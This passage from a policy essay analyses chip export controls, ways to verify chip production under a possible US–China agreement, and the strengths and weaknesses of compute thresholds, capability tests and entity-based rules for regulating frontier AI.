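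BIS has also restricted tools for other steps, such as depositing and etching materials. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) added more tools and high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions. This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. The control is aimed at chips such as Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which need the memory even if a Chinese factory makes the processor.

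Bans on chipmaking tools do not fully control equipment that has already been sold. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that, according to supporters of tighter rules, Chinese companies can buy tools for older factories, where the rules are looser, and then move them to advanced ones.

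The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, is meant to close both gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that it would ban exports of immersion machines to anyone in China and restrict five named Chinese companies and all their subsidiaries. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States applied its own to their companies. Eastland reports that the bill is due to go into the annual defence act alongside the Chip Security Act, but with a softer rule that would require toolmakers to get American permission to service existing machines instead of banning them from doing so.

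Under the MATCH Act, a president could not relax the rules alone, which would protect them from the kind of reversal that ended several of the chip rules. But Congress would also have to act to correct them. That would be a serious weakness for limits on chip performance, which Nvidia twice designed around within months. It would matter less for a list of lithography machines, because a new type of machine takes many years to develop.

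The Netherlands opposes the bill, which puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament have backed their government's opposition, and that ASML argues a ban would speed up China's development of its own tools. ASML has an obvious interest in making that argument, but it may still be right.

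### How far China has come

The EUV ban has stayed unchanged but has been only partly effective. TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 (the number is a generation's name, not a measurement), and its Chinese rival SMIC had made some by 2022 using DUV machines. TSMC's 5-nanometre chips followed in 2020. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC's newest process was an improved version of its 7-nanometre process and still well behind TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. SMIC was therefore about four years behind at 7 nanometres and more than five years behind at 5 nanometres. The gap grew where EUV begins to matter, which suggests the ban has worked, although SMIC also faced other restrictions.

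China's own machines are further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines rely on machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon, and that nobody has confirmed that the immersion machine from China's SMEE is used in production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not produced a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the EUV ban will have delayed Chinese EUV chips by roughly a decade, but that delay would end soon after the start of an agreement that began in 2029.

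Memory may be a tighter limit for now. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would use its own high-bandwidth memory in chips planned for 2026, with bandwidth of up to 4 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for Nvidia's H200. The 4-terabyte figure comes from Huawei's plan, not an independent test, and Huawei didn't say how many chips it could supply.

Domestic output is even harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell from Huawei's shipments how many processors SMIC made. Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, but some may contain processors made by TSMC. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An Ascend 910C contains two processor chips, so that stock could supply about a million accelerators, or nearly a year of shipments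 at the 2026 rate.

Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, think the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level. They wrote in April, when the bill still banned servicing. The bill now allows servicing with permission, so its effect depends on how often the US government grants it.

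### Counting chips at the factory

An agreement would need to let each government know how many chips the other was making, but unlike an export ban, it would not need to stop China from making them. Barnett judges counting chips as they are made "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold. Few factories make advanced AI chips, few companies supply the memory and EUV machines, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A way to make AI chips without huge factories would make counting much harder, but Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to let chipmaking tools spread only to countries likely to accept verification.

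The record of smuggling weakens this argument less than it first appears to. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but that only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of these chips never entered the country. Sales records quickly stop matching where the chips are after a sale, which supports counting them earlier.

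Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC are a more direct challenge because they happened at the factory. TSMC knew how many chips it was making, but not who was really buying them. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless an approved company vouches for them. The presumption also covers new designs, which a list of products would miss. Inspectors working under an agreement would have a simpler task, since they could record every AI chip that left the factory, whoever ordered it.

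They would have to count finished chips, though, not the silicon wafers that went in. A standard wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of an H100, and many turn out faulty. The share that works is called the yield. If a factory processes 10,000 such wafers a month, each percentage point of yield is 6,300 chips a month, so an operator that reported a yield of 50% but achieved 51% could hide that many. If the hidden chips performed like H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two months.

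AI help with process engineering would make this problem worse. Engineers raise yields by finding which of many machine settings cause faults, and AI can search the machines' data for patterns that people miss. There is little public evidence of how much this helps in Chinese factories, and each change still needs testing on real wafers. But a factory could make many more chips without new machines or buildings, so satellite images would not show the increase. The claim that factories change slowly is sound for new generations of lithography but much weaker for the output of existing machines.

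Counting memory stacks as well would expose much of this. Every accelerator needs a known number of them, six in an H200, and a packaging plant has to join them to the processor. Inspectors could compare the number of processors leaving one factory with the number of memory stacks arriving from another. Hiding 6,300 H200-type chips would then also mean hiding 37,800 memory stacks, probably from a different company. The comparison is less useful in a country where the state can direct both companies, and it fails if a designer finds a way to use ordinary memory.

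As with location checks, even a perfect count provides less assurance each year. At a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 2,200 over the seven years of the EUV ban. The ban kept SMIC behind TSMC, but an SMIC chip can now contribute far more to a given capability than a better chip could in 2019.

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so American and Chinese inspectors could not easily agree on whose permission they needed to enter TSMC's factories. The United States would also be asking China to open factories that China expanded largely to escape American controls. Export bans keep the supply chain concentrated for some years, as Barnett wants, but they also give China a reason to build a separate one that foreigners can't inspect.

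China could let inspectors read its lithography machines' records of the wafers they process, in exchange for continued servicing and spare parts. Foreign engineers already visit many of these machines to maintain them. China might refuse, and it could falsify records on machines that it controls, but the offer would be worth less to China once Chinese companies could maintain the machines themselves. The softened MATCH Act leaves room for such a trade because Washington can attach conditions to a permission.

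## Rules tied to models: compute thresholds and capability tests

Export rules cover chips and machines, but most laws on AI development apply to models. These laws usually set a compute threshold, and developers above it face more scrutiny, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. A US federal threshold, also 10^26, lasted less than 15 months.

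A training-compute threshold is partly a rule about chips, because it classifies models by how much computation chips did to train them. Even an accurate count may be a poor indicator of what a model can do. Separately, a threshold that suits its purpose may be impossible to check.

### Counting from the chips or from the model

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, compares two ways to calculate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. The other is the approximation used earlier, six operations per adjustable number per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days at 40% of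 peak speed to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend counting operations from the chips, because this works for any training method and reveals less about the model's design. But this method can't separate operations that the law counts from other operations on the same chips. It also misses work done on someone else's chips, for example when a developer trains on answers from another company's model.

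Neither method is much use to a regulator unless developers report the inputs honestly. Ansari notes that the American and European thresholds both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. This would allow a discrepancy as large as the difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

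A developer could also hide the training run altogether. Rahman calculates that $31 million of hardware at 34 small sites could exceed the EU threshold, while exceeding California's would take $3.8 billion at about 4,700 sites. Few companies would hide a run to avoid paperwork, since they want to sell the model afterwards, but a government breaking a treaty might.

### A threshold that nobody had crossed

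President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model known to exceed that level. The rule therefore ended before any released model was known to have exceeded its threshold, and for reasons unrelated to better training methods.

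According to Ansari, the order also required reporting of clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, a size that xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, nine months after the order. Developers reached this threshold before they reached the order's threshold for models. A hardware rule can also become outdated quickly if its threshold depends on how much hardware companies buy.

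| Rule | Threshold | Known models above it | What happened to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | None released before it ended | Revoked after 15 months |
| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025 | Still in force in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | 2 by mid-2025 | Still 10^26 in May 2026 |

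The model counts come from Epoch AI, which estimated many of the figures. It listed another 22 models that might be above 10^25 FLOP. When it inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the number of models a threshold covers is uncertain.

### Europe's threshold is too low and too high

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that such an act does not need full approval from Parliament. Parliament and the member states have three months to object.

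The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would brief member states in September 2025 on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note still listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April.

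In July the EU postponed other parts of the Act but kept the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, took effect in August. The news site Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about their safety measures. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Act could keep up with developments and pointed to the advice of a 60-member scientific panel.

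Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that regulators could examine properly. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2026 were very uncertain, with the highest at 2,007.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would probably help only briefly. Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6x a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Its median projection is around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. The higher threshold would then cover about as many models as 10^25 did in mid-2025, which is already more than Erben and colleagues want. By 2030 it would cover more than 200.

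But a higher threshold would miss more models with a given capability. If the compute needed for a capability has fallen by a factor of three each year since European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a model that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 4 × 10^23 now, far below either threshold.

Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold therefore depends on the rule's purpose. It should raise the threshold about tenfold every 18 months if it wants to examine only the newest and largest models, but cut it to a third of its value each year if it wants to cover every model as capable as those of 2023. Erben and colleagues prefer the first aim, partly because a lower threshold would cover a great many older models. They would use other rules as powerful capabilities spread to cheaper models.

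### Tests that last for months

A regulator could avoid this choice by testing what models can do. Unfortunately, a test soon stops distinguishing the best models from one another.

The ARC-AGI-3 test places an AI system in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), the non-profit that created the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% in March. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

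In a little over five months, the ratio of points won to points missed rose from about 1:199 to 1.7:1, roughly tripling each month. A test separates models well when their scores are between about 10% and 90%. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the ratio by 81, which would take four months at that rate. This estimate is based on very few models, and progress may be less regular on other tests. Still, the three months allowed for objections to an EU delegated act could take up most of the time in which such a test is useful.

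A model's score also depends on the harness, the program that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. A law that applied to models scoring above 80% would have covered Astra based on the second result but not the first.

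Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, so Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, after Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a rule had relied on the original test, those errors would have given a developer fined under it good grounds to appeal.

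Regulators could combine many tests instead of relying on one. A proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also from the Commission's research centre, uses a statistical method to extract a general measure of capability from varied tests. If enough models have scores on both the old and new tests, regulators could replace a saturated test without starting again.

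Such a measure would suit the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That definition can't go out of date the way a fixed score can. But a model could fall below the threshold because others had improved, without becoming any less dangerous.

Capability tests are harder to use between rival governments than at home. A verifier needs access to the model, while chip-based checks can measure compute without it. The developer could also train the model to fail the tests.

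### Thresholds that name a harm

Some AI companies have safety frameworks, which set out precautions for models that reach certain levels of danger. These levels describe harmful things a model could do, not scores on a test. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. That definition could still make sense in ten years, even if every test used to apply it had changed.

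OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, as a precaution. It named Astra as its first Critical model in September, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. A danger threshold works as intended when a model reaches it, unlike a test, which becomes useless once every leading model passes it. The short gap of seven months between the two levels therefore doesn't mean the definition had failed.

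A broad capability definition lasts longer, but someone still has to decide when a model meets it, and the breadth leaves more room for dispute. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it took until September to say that it was. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A rival government could look at the same evidence and disagree.

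A company can keep its definitions but weaken the consequences attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An agreement between governments could borrow the definitions, but it would need consequences that no company could change by itself.

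### A filter or a verdict

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore what happens after training. Ansari cites other researchers who list four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an already trained model, or spend more compute on each answer.

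Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, took a more favourable view in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) and developed it in a later paper with Leonie Koessler. They consider training compute the best available first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but think other evidence should decide what the developer must do. A regulator can estimate training compute before training starts, when it is too early to run a capability test. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

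Hooker's criticism is a bigger problem for a ban than for a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. The AI Act also lets developers argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below that threshold. MIRI's draft ban above 10^24 FLOP has less room for error because it is meant to stop dangerous models from being built, and it would rely on the relationship between compute and risk that Hooker says is unstable.

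Compute thresholds could stop working even as a filter if developers kept improving the same base model with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues say this would make thresholds ineffective as a preventive tool, but they saw no sign of it in 2025. The long series of OpenAI models built on one base model, mentioned earlier, is at least a partial sign. But much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute, and a rule that counts all of a model's training would include that compute.

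### Regulating the developer

The model is becoming a less useful unit for rules. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them as two. If a company updates a model continuously, there may be no single training run to report.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a way around this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate frontier AI developers, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development to decide which companies are covered. The duties could cover everything a company does, including research and models it uses only internally.

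Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP somewhat supports this idea. The 33 models came from just 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator wouldn't have to know about any more organisations if one of these companies released another model. A rule about companies also wouldn't need a new threshold each time they found a better way to train models, at least while frontier AI remained expensive.

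If developing capable models became cheap, a spending threshold would miss small developers, just as a compute threshold misses small training runs. Automated research could make this happen sooner by letting a company with few staff do the work of a much larger one. Companies could also stay under the threshold by spreading their spending among subsidiaries. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year.

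Rules tied to companies would be hard to verify between the United States and China. A government can demand accounts from its own companies, but a secret project inside a rival's defence ministry may have no accounts that foreigners can see, though it would still need chips.

### Easy to amend, hard to repeal

A rule's legal form can matter as much as what it regulates. Biden created a reporting threshold by executive order, so Trump could remove it without Congress. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by itself, but abolishing the duties attached to it takes a new law. The threshold can therefore go out of date without putting the whole system at risk.

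The power to amend isn't enough if nobody has to use it, as the Commission's long review shows. A fixed timetable would help. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, though legislators can ignore the advice. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so a change doesn't surprise a developer in the middle of a training run.

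The threshold could also move automatically, for example by being set at a tenth of the compute in the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might choose what to disclose, and when, to influence the threshold. It also wouldn't account for better methods. A more basic problem for a treaty that limits AI development is that the limit would rise whenever someone trained a larger model.

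A threshold set in money rises in FLOP without an amendment, because the same sum buys more computation as chips get cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a training cost of $100 million. But the rising limit again exempts larger training runs, even though better training methods are a reason to lower it.

A treaty could separate amending a rule from repealing it, as Europe does. MIRI's draft does this in part, since its technical body can change the training limit, but the change lasts only if the United States and China approve it.
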